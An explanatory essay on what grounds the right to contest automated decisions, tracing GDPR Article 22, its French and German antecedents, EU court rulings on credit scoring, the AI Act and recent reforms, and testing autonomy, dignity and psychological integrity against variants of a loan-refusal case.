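# Autonomy, Dignity or Psychological Integrity: What Grounds a Right to Contest Automated Decisions

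## The right, the three proposed grounds and the evidence for them

A right to contest automated decisions lets a person challenge a decision that a computer system has made about them, and obliges someone to answer the challenge. For example, a self-employed upholsterer might apply on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000 to replace her van. The bank uses a scoring model, a program that estimates from the records of past borrowers how likely a new one is to repay. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and she is refused within a minute, without any employee having looked at her file. In the EU, the main provision for someone in this position is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

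Lawyers and philosophers disagree about why someone refused a loan should have a right to contest the decision. Some appeal to something about the person: her autonomy, her dignity, or the integrity of her mind. Others give more practical reasons. Scoring models make mistakes, and an appeal catches some of them. A procedure in which people can speak may be fairer than one in which they can't, and a bank that never has to justify its refusals may have too much power over people who need its money. If the right exists only to correct errors, it should weaken as models improve, and a good enough model would make it unnecessary. But greater accuracy wouldn't answer the objection that a bank shouldn't sort people as if they were objects.

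### Article 22, applied to the loan

The general rule, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) splits this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must come from automated processing alone, and its effects must be significant enough.

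The loan refusal meets the condition about effects, because recital 71 of the GDPR gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties on their own.) It is harder to tell whether there is a "decision" when the bank buys the score from a credit bureau, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the bureau's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On the "solely" condition, Rijo reports that the European data protection authorities, in guidelines of 2017, wanted human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every score without thinking.

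The phrase "right not to be subject" could mean that the bank only has to act if the applicant objects, or that the bank may not automate the decision in the first place. The authorities read it as the second, a prohibition. In their view, unless an exception applies, the bank breaks the law as soon as it issues the refusal, even if the applicant doesn't complain or know about it.

There are three exceptions, and a bank would probably invoke the one for contracts, which permits a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract with the person. Whether it covers an automated loan decision depends on how strictly "necessary" is interpreted. Under a strict interpretation, the automation is only convenient for the bank, because a loan officer could have read the file. Under a lenient one, it is necessary because no bank could otherwise offer instant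 credit to thousands of people a day.

EU lawmakers are now rewriting this point. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, the European Commission proposed a looser test of necessity. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council presidency's compromise draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), returned to the language of a right but kept a recital under which a bank could automate a decision that a human could also take. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects in February. The present wording stands until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

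The bank could also rely on explicit consent if she ticked a box agreeing to automated assessment, though that consent may not have been free if the bank offered no other way to apply. The remaining exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, and it matters more for tax offices and benefit agencies than for an ordinary lender.

Where the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide at least three safeguards. The applicant can obtain human intervention, which in practice means that someone at the bank with the power to change the outcome reviews her file. She can express her point of view, for example by explaining that her income fell last year because she spent eleven weeks in hospital, and that it has since recovered. She can also contest the decision by arguing that the refusal was wrong, and the bank must deal with her argument. However,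 the reviewer acts "on the part of the controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, so the bank reviews its own decision. Article 22 also sets no standard for the review. The reviewer might ask whether the bank followed its own lending rules, whether the model works for people with irregular incomes, or whether this applicant is a good risk, and the outcome can depend on which question the reviewer asks.

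Where a statute authorises the decision, it must lay down "suitable measures" of its own, which need not be the same as the three safeguards. That may be why the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* tells the public only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

The GDPR sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. If the model draws on the applicant's bank statements and treats her payments to a clinic as a sign of risk, the contract exception no longer suffices. The bank needs either her explicit consent to the use of the health data or a basis in law that rests on substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

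The right in Article 22 applies only when no human makes the decision. If a loan officer had refused her after a careless thirty seconds with the file, Article 22 would give her nothing, however bad the reasoning, though other laws might help her. Anyone defending the right therefore has to explain why people should be able to challenge automated decisions in particular, and not just important decisions in general, or else concede that the law draws its line in the wrong place.

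### Four claims that people run together

Discussions of Article 22 involve at least four separate claims, and a bank could honour any one of them while denying the rest. The terms "the right to a human" and "the right to an explanation" are often used as though they meant the same thing.

The claim not to have a machine decide one's case concerns how the bank makes its initial decision. The careless loan officer fully satisfies this claim because the applicant gets a human decision, even though it comes with no reasons and no appeal.

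A right to human intervention entitles her afterwards to have a person with power over the outcome look at the case. That person could agree with the score without hearing from her.

A right to contest is a claim to challenge the decision and have the challenge answered. It does not by itself require a human to answer. The bank could use a second program to read her letter about the hospital stay, recalculate, and either grant the loan or explain why the letter makes no difference. It is easy to assume that a right to contest includes a right to human intervention because the GDPR puts both in the same sentence.

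The claim to an explanation has the most awkward place in the law. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but Article 22(3), the binding provision, omits it. Separate articles on transparency and access oblige the bank to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 as the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied. The applicant might therefore receive a clear and honest letter about how much irregular income affected her score, but have no means of changing the result.

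These claims are connected. It is hard to contest a refusal without knowing which figure led to it, so someone who cares only about contestation has a reason to want an explanation too, but only as much as the challenge needs. Someone who thinks the bank owes her reasons regardless of what she does with them will want an explanation even when no appeal is possible.

Lawmakers can also separate the claims. According to Rijo, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve special category data. British applicants have thus largely lost the claim not to have a machine decide their case, but they keep protections that apply after the decision. Whether this loss is serious depends on the purpose of the claim.

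### What it means to ground a right

The ground of a right is the interest or value that justifies it. A right imposes a duty on someone else, here the bank, and the ground makes that duty reasonable to impose. The ground also determines who holds the right, what triggers it and what the other party must do. It is distinct from the legislators' motives, since a parliament may pass a good law for bad reasons or, quite often, for several reasons that its members never reconcile.

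One way to identify the ground of the right is to ask who would object to a substitute for appeals. The bank might, for example, propose to replace individual appeals with outside auditors, who would examine a large random sample of refusals every month and correct the model whenever they found a fault. If this would prevent more wrongful refusals than appeals ever did, someone who values appeals for their results should accept the change, perhaps gladly. But someone who thinks the bank owes each applicant a hearing will say that the upholsterer has lost something, and that fairer treatment of next year's applicants does not make up for that loss.

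The two reactions reflect two kinds of ground for the right. One is good results, such as fewer errors or less discrimination. On this ground, the case for the right weakens if something else works better or if the burden of appeals outweighs their benefits. The other is the person's standing, which justifies the right by what others owe her as the kind of being she is. Burden and effectiveness still matter when designing the procedure, but they don't decide whether she has a claim. This second ground is more secure but harder to establish, because its defenders can't point to an outcome that everybody already wants.

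Nothing stops a right from having grounds of both kinds. The trouble starts when they recommend different things.

In *Binary Governance* (2019), an article on how the GDPR regulates algorithms, the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski draws a widely used distinction between dignitary, justificatory and instrumental reasons for regulating automated decisions. Dignitary reasons concern respect for the individual, and include the objection that it is wrong to handle a person as an interchangeable bundle of data. Worries about autonomy also belong under this heading. Justificatory reasons concern legitimacy. A decision-maker with power over people should be able to show that its decisions rest on acceptable reasons, and a correlation that predicts loan default may not be one. Instrumental reasons concern correcting problems such as error and bias.

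Kaminski's instrumental reasons correspond to grounds in good results, and the dignitary reasons correspond mostly to grounds in standing. Justificatory reasons are harder to place, because a bank might owe reasons to the individual applicant, or requiring lenders to give reasons might make them better lenders. Kaminski's division is a good starting point, but it is too coarse to show what grounds the right, because it groups autonomy with dignity and has no obvious place for harm to a person's mind.

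### Autonomy, dignity and psychological integrity

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own values and reasons. It requires abilities, such as forming plans and revising them as one learns more, and circumstances in which those abilities are useful. It does not include control over other people's choices. The bank is entitled to decide whom it lends to, so a refusal can ruin the applicant's plans without affecting her autonomy. Anyone who appeals to autonomy therefore has to show that the way the bank refused her, and not just the refusal itself, interferes with her running of her own life. Autonomy can serve as either kind of ground. It can be a goal to promote, so that more people lead self-directed lives, or something each person is entitled to have respected, whether or not doing so increases autonomy overall.

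Dignity here means a person's standing as someone whom others may not treat as a mere object. Everyday speech also uses the word for composure or self-respect, but this standing does not vary from day to day as those can. A person can suffer a violation of dignity without feeling it, and can feel humiliated when nobody has violated anything. German constitutional law has a similar test, the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it makes a person a mere object. The idea also appears in commentary on the GDPR. Thomas Helbing's practitioner's guide, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes the provision as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The word "mere" is important because banks, hospitals and bus companies all treat people partly as cases, and doing so does not always violate their dignity.

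Psychological integrity is the wholeness of a person's mind, protected against serious interference. Many writers call it "mental integrity". The concept is modelled on bodily integrity. Just as others may not cut into my body without my agreement, on this view there are things they may not do to my mind. The usual examples are forced psychiatric treatment and certain interrogation methods. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects physical and mental integrity side by side. Psychological integrity overlaps with autonomy but is distinct from it, since someone could cause a person lasting psychological damage without changing her choices, or block most of her choices without damaging her mind. The interference must be serious because a right against all unwelcome mental effects, including boredom and disappointment at a refused loan, would forbid most of social life.

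### Four variants of the loan case

Nearly every ground supports some claim by the applicant in the basic case, so that case is a poor test of how the grounds differ. The following changes to the case are meant to make the grounds lead to different results.

Suppose an automated system rejects a woman's loan application, and the bank writes that it "was unable to approve" the loan. She assumes that a person read the form and borrows from her brother instead. She feels neither humiliated nor helpless, so a ground that depends on her experience gives her little basis for a right to contest the decision. If dignity is a matter of standing, her ignorance doesn't remove the wrong and may even be part of it. Someone concerned with autonomy might say that she is now making plans based on a false belief about her situation. The case also matters for how the right is designed, because a right that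 she must invoke is useless to her if she doesn't know she has it.

When an applicant can't afford a loan, and any competent reviewer who saw all the facts would agree, reviewing the bank's refusal would cost the bank money and gain her nothing. Someone who defends the right on grounds of accuracy therefore seems to have no reason to insist on a review. They could reply that nobody knows the refusal is correct until somebody checks, and that a rule has to cover all applicants at once. But this justifies checking the decision and leaves open whether she needs to take part. People who believe the bank owes her a hearing think it owes her one even when the refusal is correct.

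If a loan officer signs two hundred automated decision letters in an afternoon without opening any of the files, the signatures should make no legal difference. *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, a Hogan Lovells note on the Spanish regulator's guidance, takes "solely" automated to mean without "meaningful and active human participation". The signatures don't change the accuracy of the decisions either. An applicant may well feel better for seeing one, which is a problem for anyone who measures the value of human involvement by how people feel about it. The signature might still do some good if it gives her, or a court, a named person to hold responsible.

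**The better machine.** She contests the refusal, and a second program reviews it. The program considers her letter about the hospital stay, gives less weight to the dip in her income, and replies with reasons she can understand and dispute. According to the bank's own records, it makes fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals than the human reviewers. Judged by results, requiring a human reviewer would mean more wrongful refusals, and someone would have to justify those to the people refused. The process may also satisfy autonomy, if what matters is that she can give reasons and receive them. Someone who thinks that dignity requires recognition by another person will still object. Of the four variants, this one most clearly separates a right to contest from a right to human intervention.

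### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on these questions comes from legal texts, philosophical arguments, experiments and surveys, and the records of institutions that review decisions. It is easy to overstate what any of these sources shows.

Statutes, drafting papers and judgments show what lawmakers chose and which reasons they gave. They also have authority, since a judge must apply Article 22 whether or not its rationale is sound. But a reason given in a recital may still be a bad one, and when the same law mentions dignity, fairness and accuracy, we can rarely tell from the text alone which of them grounds the right.

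Philosophical arguments address the question directly. A philosopher starts from a value, works out what right would follow from it, and tests the result against cases like the four above. These arguments are weakest where they rely on judgments about cases, on which thoughtful people differ, or on unexamined factual premises. For example, a philosopher may assume, perhaps wrongly, that people can't plan around a system they don't understand, or that human reviewers notice what models miss.

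Experiments can check some of those premises. A researcher might give all participants the same loan refusal, randomly telling half that it came from a loan officer and half that it came from an algorithm, and compare how fairly each group feels treated. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from what they were told about the decision-maker. These experiments usually sacrifice some realism, since most participants only imagine needing the loan.

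Records of actual reviews involve real stakes but lack a controlled comparison. They can show how many people ask for a review, how long it takes and how often the reviewer changes the result. If reviewers overturn 40 per cent of appealed decisions, the error rate for all decisions could still be different, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, as are people with time and a lawyer. A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the decisions were accurate or that reviewers deferred to the score.

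No survey can settle the moral question by itself. Suppose that nine in ten respondents want a human to decide on their loan. That shows a preference, which may rest on a mistaken belief about how accurate loan officers are. People also want things that nobody owes them, and they put up with treatment that they could rightly refuse. Getting from the finding to a right requires a moral premise that surveys cannot supply, such as that institutions should not impose procedures which most people find degrading.

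How much survey evidence matters also depends on the ground for the right. If the right protects psychological integrity, evidence of how opaque decisions affect people's minds is highly relevant, though a rating of "somewhat upset" falls well short of serious interference. A right grounded in dignity, which concerns people's standing, could hold even if hardly anyone felt wronged. Its defenders would still need to explain why people whose dignity was at stake saw nothing wrong with how they were treated.

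## What legislators and courts say the right is for

### From a French ban to the "data shadow"

The right in Article 22 is about forty years older than the GDPR, and lawmakers have given different reasons for it at different times. France had the first version, in its law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. Parliament passed the law after a scandal over SAFARI, a government project that would have linked the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. *Le Monde* had revealed the project in 1974. Under the law's opening article, computing must serve every citizen and may not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties.

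Article 2 of that law covered decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. It barred courts from basing such a decision on an automated profile of someone's personality. Public authorities and companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis. The law made no exception for contracts or consent, and the ban applied however accurate the profile was. A parliament worried mainly about mistakes would have had little reason to write it that way. The article fits better with the idea that only people should judge people. That idea concerns the person's standing and is close to dignity, although the article doesn't use the word.

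Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that others used against them. The right applied even when a decision was not solely automated, so the upholsterer could have disputed the scoring method even if a loan officer had made the final decision. The wording did not require a human to answer her. The earliest law therefore already separated the right to contest from the limit on machine decisions, and gave the right to contest a wider scope.

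The German argument began with the Census Act of 1983, which required residents to answer questions about their homes and jobs and let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. Citizens filed constitutional complaints, and on 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the census but struck down that use of the answers. It derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the Basic Law's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality. Under this right, each person may in principle decide when, and within what limits, to disclose facts about their own life.

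The Court relied largely on autonomy. It argued that people who can't tell what others know about them lose some of their freedom to plan and decide. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record attendance at a political meeting may stay at home. The Court added that this damages democracy as well as the individual, because a free society depends on citizens who can act and take part.

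The judgment gave no one a right to contest an automated decision, and treating it as the source of one is a stretch. It concerned what others may know about a person, whereas the upholsterer is complaining about what the bank did with information that she largely handed over herself. Part of the argument does apply to her. If she doesn't know what lowers a credit score, she may avoid lawful things, such as paying a clinic by card, in case they count against her. But that is a reason to tell people in advance how scoring works, because an appeal after the refusal comes too late to prevent this.

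The European Commission took up the French idea in September 1990, in its proposal for a European Community data protection directive. In the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that the provision protected a person's interest "in participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". It argued that powerful public and private institutions held extensive profiles of people, and that if they decided on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone, that person would lose any capacity to influence the decision.

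The Commission was concerned that people had no say in what large institutions did to them, which is a different reason from the one implied by the French ban. This concern supports procedural justice, the fairness of the way a decision is reached, and a limit on domination, meaning power over people that nobody holds to account. It could also support autonomy, if some influence over important decisions is part of running one's own life. It gives much less support to a ban, because a person can take part in a decision that a computer makes, provided that what she says can change the result.

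In its amended proposal of October 1992, the Commission raised a new concern. The output of increasingly sophisticated software had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. The Commission said that human judgment must have its place, and that an employer, for example, should not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. It did not mean to cover a cash machine that refuses to pay out because the customer has exceeded a credit limit, since the machine applies a rule to a balance and does not assess the customer's personality.

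The 1990 memorandum focused on the person subject to the decision, while the 1992 memorandum focused mostly on the official or manager making it. The later reason supports accuracy, since an official who defers to the machine will pass on its mistakes, and accountability, since somebody ought to answer for the decision. But it does not fit the provision well, because deference is a danger when a human is present and trusts the score, and the provision applied only when the decision rested on automated processing alone.

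Article 15 of the directive, as passed in 1995, let a company automate a decision about a contract without any safeguards if the person got what they had asked for. Only a refusal required measures such as letting the person put their point of view. This distinction makes sense if the right protects people against bad outcomes or lets them argue for better ones, but it makes little sense if the wrong lies in having a machine assess one's personality, because a successful applicant has gone through the same assessment. The GDPR later dropped the distinction.

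### Error and discrimination, or dignity

In March 2014, the European Parliament voted for a stronger rule than the one now in the GDPR. Under its version, significant decisions based on profiling could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and they had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the result. Negotiators later dropped "predominantly" and moved the explanation from the article to recital 71.

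Recital 71 contains the fullest statement of reasons in the GDPR, and most of it is about the quality of decisions. Controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate and keep the risk of error to a minimum. They should also prevent discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Taken alone, this passage supports grounding the right in good results, but it describes duties that controllers must carry out whether or not anybody complains. A bank could fulfil them by testing its model thoroughly and fixing every fault, without hearing from a single applicant. The passage is therefore a much better explanation of why lawmakers wanted careful models than of why they gave each person a right to contest decisions.

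Knockaert (2021) writes in *The GDPR and Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the regulation requires fair processing, which it ties to transparency, security and the rights of the person, but does not address whether the result itself must be fair. If Knockaert is right, someone who contests a refusal has a procedure to use but no standard of fairness to cite against the outcome. Knockaert explains the right to human intervention as preventing "a total submission of the human being to software and algorithms". This explanation is much closer to dignity than anything in recital 71.

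The recital also states that a solely automated decision "should not concern a child". Errors and discrimination hurt adults as well, so they can't explain why children should get special treatment. Lawmakers may have thought that children are less able to argue back or to give meaningful consent. Either explanation makes the person's ability to act on their own behalf part of what the right protects. This is some evidence for autonomy in a text that otherwise focuses on preventing errors and discrimination.

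The preamble to Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, refers to the need to secure human dignity and, in the same sentence, to personal autonomy based on a person's right to control their data. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened the modernised version for signature in October 2018. The official explanatory report adds that dignity requires safeguards so that data processing does not treat individuals as "mere objects", wording that is close to the object formula of German constitutional law.

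Article 9 gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Under this wording, the wrong is deciding about someone without listening to them. A state or company can avoid it by listening, so the article falls short of a strict ban. According to the explanatory report, the person might argue that the data are inaccurate, that the profile doesn't suit their situation, or that some other factor should affect the result. Most of these practical points would matter even to someone who cared only about accuracy. The convention justifies the right by appeal to dignity and autonomy, but it requires a hearing, much like the one the Commission had in mind in 1990.

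The sentence on dignity in the preamble to Convention 108+ applies to the whole treaty. It does not give dignity as the reason for Article 9 in particular, and it would serve equally well as a reason for the rules on data security.

### A prohibition, or a right that someone must invoke

The 1995 directive required member states to "grant the right" not to be subject to certain automated decisions, which they interpreted differently. Germany prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 let a person send the company a written notice requiring it not to decide by automated means alone. A British applicant who sent no notice had far less protection. The GDPR kept the ambiguous phrase, and the dispute over its meaning continued under Article 22.

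Luca Tosoni argued in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) that a person must invoke the right. The article's wording supports this reading, as does its place in the chapter on the rights of data subjects, next to the right to object to processing. EU lawmakers could also have written an explicit ban, as they did in the directive on police data, which they passed together with the GDPR. That directive requires member states to prohibit comparable decisions unless a law authorises them.

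The strongest reply to the view that automated decisions are lawful until someone objects is that it would leave people who don't object without the safeguards in Article 22(3). Those safeguards apply only to decisions that rely on the contract or consent exceptions, and a bank wouldn't need an exception if the applicant hadn't objected. Someone who had explicitly consented to automation would then be better protected than someone who had never heard of automated decisions, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

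In 2023 the Court of Justice agreed with the regulators that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can violate even if no one invokes it. That settles the point in EU law for now, but leaves open what the prohibition is for.

The two readings suit different grounds. A right that the person must invoke fits autonomy because it leaves the choice with her, and she may prefer a machine because it is quick or because she distrusts loan officers. But this works only for people who know that they have a choice. A prohibition also protects the applicant who thinks a human read her form, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for her to complain. That suits dignity, since a person's standing doesn't depend on whether she complains. It also suits a limit on domination. It can even suit accuracy, if lawmakers believe that unsupervised models do widespread damage that individual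 applicants are badly placed to see.

Article 22's prohibition does not by itself show that the right is grounded in dignity. A ban that yields to explicit consent and to the needs of a contract looks more like a default rule than the protection of something inviolable. The French ban of 1978 is better evidence for a dignity ground because no company could avoid it by having people tick a consent box. Article 22 is a mixture, since the ban applies automatically, but once an exception lifts it, the person has to request human intervention and make her own case.

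### The Court of Justice on credit scores

The 2023 case came from a refusal much like the upholsterer's. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the bureau to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ considered false. SCHUFA revealed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

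The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no further action, and OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. It pointed out that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost every case, yet the banks generally didn't know how the score came about. The bureau had that information but said that it didn't make the decision.

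In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that the bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A narrower reading would have let companies escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. According to Knockaert, the German Federal Court had in 2014 treated even minimal human involvement as enough to avoid the equivalent rule in the old directive. The 2023 ruling also moved EU law away from that approach.

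The Court said that the purpose of Article 22 is to protect people against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms. It explained those risks by citing recital 71, which addresses errors and discriminatory effects. This is the clearest judicial statement of what the right is for, and it is mostly about results. The Court did not base its conclusion on dignity. It was also concerned that companies could evade Article 22 by outsourcing the calculation. That concern is compatible with nearly every ground for the right, because a company shouldn't be able to remove the protection this way, whatever the right protects.

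The holding makes remedies awkward, because if the bureau made the decision, Article 22(3) obliges the bureau to provide human intervention. An employee there can correct the upholsterer's score but can't grant her the €8,000 loan. That may be enough for someone concerned with accuracy, since the error was in the score and a corrected one will help with every later application. But someone who thinks whoever refused her owes her a hearing will want the bank to listen too.

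*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated check had found CK's creditworthiness insufficient. CK asked the credit agency to explain. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, and a federal court agreed that the agency had not done so. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to act on the ground that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what information a person is entitled to receive.

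On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Sending the algorithm or a detailed account of every computational step doesn't meet this duty, because an ordinary person could not use either. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. The upholsterer's letter could say, for instance, that she would have passed the cut-off if she had earned as much last year as the year before. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law can't set a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets are involved.

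The Court explained its reasons more fully here than in SCHUFA. It held that, in the context of automated decisions, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights to express a point of view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully serve their purpose if people had to argue without understanding why they had lost. The explanation has to suit the person who receives it because it is a means of challenging the decision. The Court chose the form most useful for arguing one's own case, whereas an auditor looking for bias would rather have the formula and a large sample of decisions.

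That choice lends some support to what the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers. It is also compatible with a concern for accuracy, since people who understand a refusal are more likely to find any mistake in it, and the Court linked the explanation to the same "particular risks" as in SCHUFA. But the Court's extensive attention to what CK personally could understand is hard to reconcile with the view that the right is only a form of quality control.

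### An explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

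Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers decisions by a loan officer who carelessly follows the score, which Article 22 does not. This extension would be pointless if the only problem were machines deciding alone. It fits the Commission's 1992 worry about deference much better than Article 22 does. But Article 86 provides neither human intervention nor a right to contest. According to the Act's recitals, the explanation it requires should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights have to come from some other law.

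It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It falls under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, but a separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some of the Act's deadlines. The Council adopted that law on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and the delayed deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's proposal for the law delayed the sections that classify systems as high-risk and impose duties on their makers and users, but it did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Under that scheme, the upholsterer has had a right to an explanation since August, but a lender could reply that its scoring system won't count as high-risk until the classification rules apply, in December 2027 at the latest.

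The word "health" in Article 86 is the closest any of these laws and rulings comes to psychological integrity. The GDPR's first recital relies on the right to data protection in Article 8 of the EU Charter, not the right to physical and mental integrity in Article 3. Nobody in this drafting history seems to have considered that an automated refusal might injure a person's mind. Advocates of psychological integrity as the ground have to argue that lawmakers overlooked this harm, which is quite possible, but the record gives them little support.

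### Keeping the safeguards and dropping the prohibition

In 2022 the British government announced that it would turn Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely does that. A company no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law before it automates most significant decisions, but it must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

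The UK Parliament evidently did not regard a solely automated decision as wrong in itself, since people can use the Act's safeguards only after the decision has been made. The Act protects the chance to correct a decision or to be heard about it. This fits well with grounding the right in accuracy or procedural justice. It also fits the view that a bank respects a person's dignity by responding properly when she objects, but not the view that dignity rules out judging her by machine at all.

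The British Act, however, requires a human to be available. A legislature interested only in correcting errors could have required an effective review and let companies choose how to provide it, even with a second program if that worked better. The Act's drafters may have assumed that humans are better at catching machines' mistakes, felt that a person should be able to reach another person, or simply kept the earlier wording. The Act works the same way in each case, so we can't tell from its text which explanation is right.

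Critics of the reform also tend to undervalue the duty to inform people about automated decisions. An applicant who wrongly believes that a human read her form gets no benefit from a right to contest unless she is told otherwise. But she then has to act, whereas a prohibition would have protected her even if she did nothing.

In the EU, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 seemed to move toward the British approach. It replaced the "right not to be subject" with a sentence under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three existing cases of contract, law and consent. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier.

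That criticism is partly about tone. A rule that permits something *only* in three cases still forbids it in all others. The Commission's proposal was also clearer than the present law on the old dispute about whether the right must be invoked, because nobody could have argued from its wording that an applicant must first object. The substantive change was to the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could rely on it even if a loan officer was available. Because so many automated decisions about consumers concern contracts, a generous exception could leave little for the prohibition to cover.

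The Commission's reasons for the GDPR amendments have little to do with the person subject to an automated decision. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an official summary of the proposal, gives their aims as boosting innovation and helping organisations to comply while keeping the core of the regulation intact. The Commission did not explain what the right was for, and reducing a burden did not require it to.

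By March 2026, the member states appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22 from the Council's first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The presidency's draft of 21 May restores the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision, with the three exceptions and the same safeguards as today. But the accompanying recital, as published by the Council of the EU, still lets a bank automate a decision that a loan officer could take. Where several automated solutions work equally well, the bank should choose the least intrusive, but it need not consider having a loan officer decide instead.

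The return to the older wording therefore protects less than it seems to. It restores the language of individual rights, but also the ambiguity that the Court of Justice had to resolve in 2023, and the recital encourages banks to automate their lending. The Court would presumably keep reading the phrase as a prohibition. The practical difference from the Commission's text would depend on how much weight judges gave the recital when deciding what "necessary" means.

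The May wording went through further drafts before the member states agreed their position on 21 October, so it shows the direction they were taking but not necessarily where they settled. Ambassadors had failed to adopt a compromise two weeks earlier, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final version. The objections Rudl reports from Berlin concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, and Cornelißen adds trade secrets. Article 22 apparently didn't divide them, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* doesn't mention it among the amendments to the GDPR.

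Parliament's committees on civil liberties and industry published a joint draft report in late June. It largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft from the civil liberties side, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A draft report reflects only the views of the members who wrote it, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Parliament therefore has not yet agreed on wording for Article 22, and negotiations with the Council are on hold until it does. Governments usually argue for weaker data protection in these disputes, and the campaign group Liberties expressed surprise in the summer that the Council had become the defender of the GDPR's core protections.

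### Several purposes, and possibly a mistaken one

Counting the documents that support each purpose is a poor way to decide what the right is for, because the documents aren't independent of one another. Recital 71 and two judgments support accuracy. The 1990 memorandum, the requirement in Convention 108+ to consider a person's views, and much of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling support participation. A preamble and, less explicitly, the French ban support dignity. But the Court of Justice relied on recital 71 because its job was to interpret the GDPR, so its agreement with the recital adds authority without adding a second argument. Members of a parliament can also vote for the same sentence for different reasons. Some may dislike machines judging people, others may expect fewer mistakes, and the rest may have no view on its purpose. Such a law has several purposes, and reading it more closely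 won't show which one matters most.

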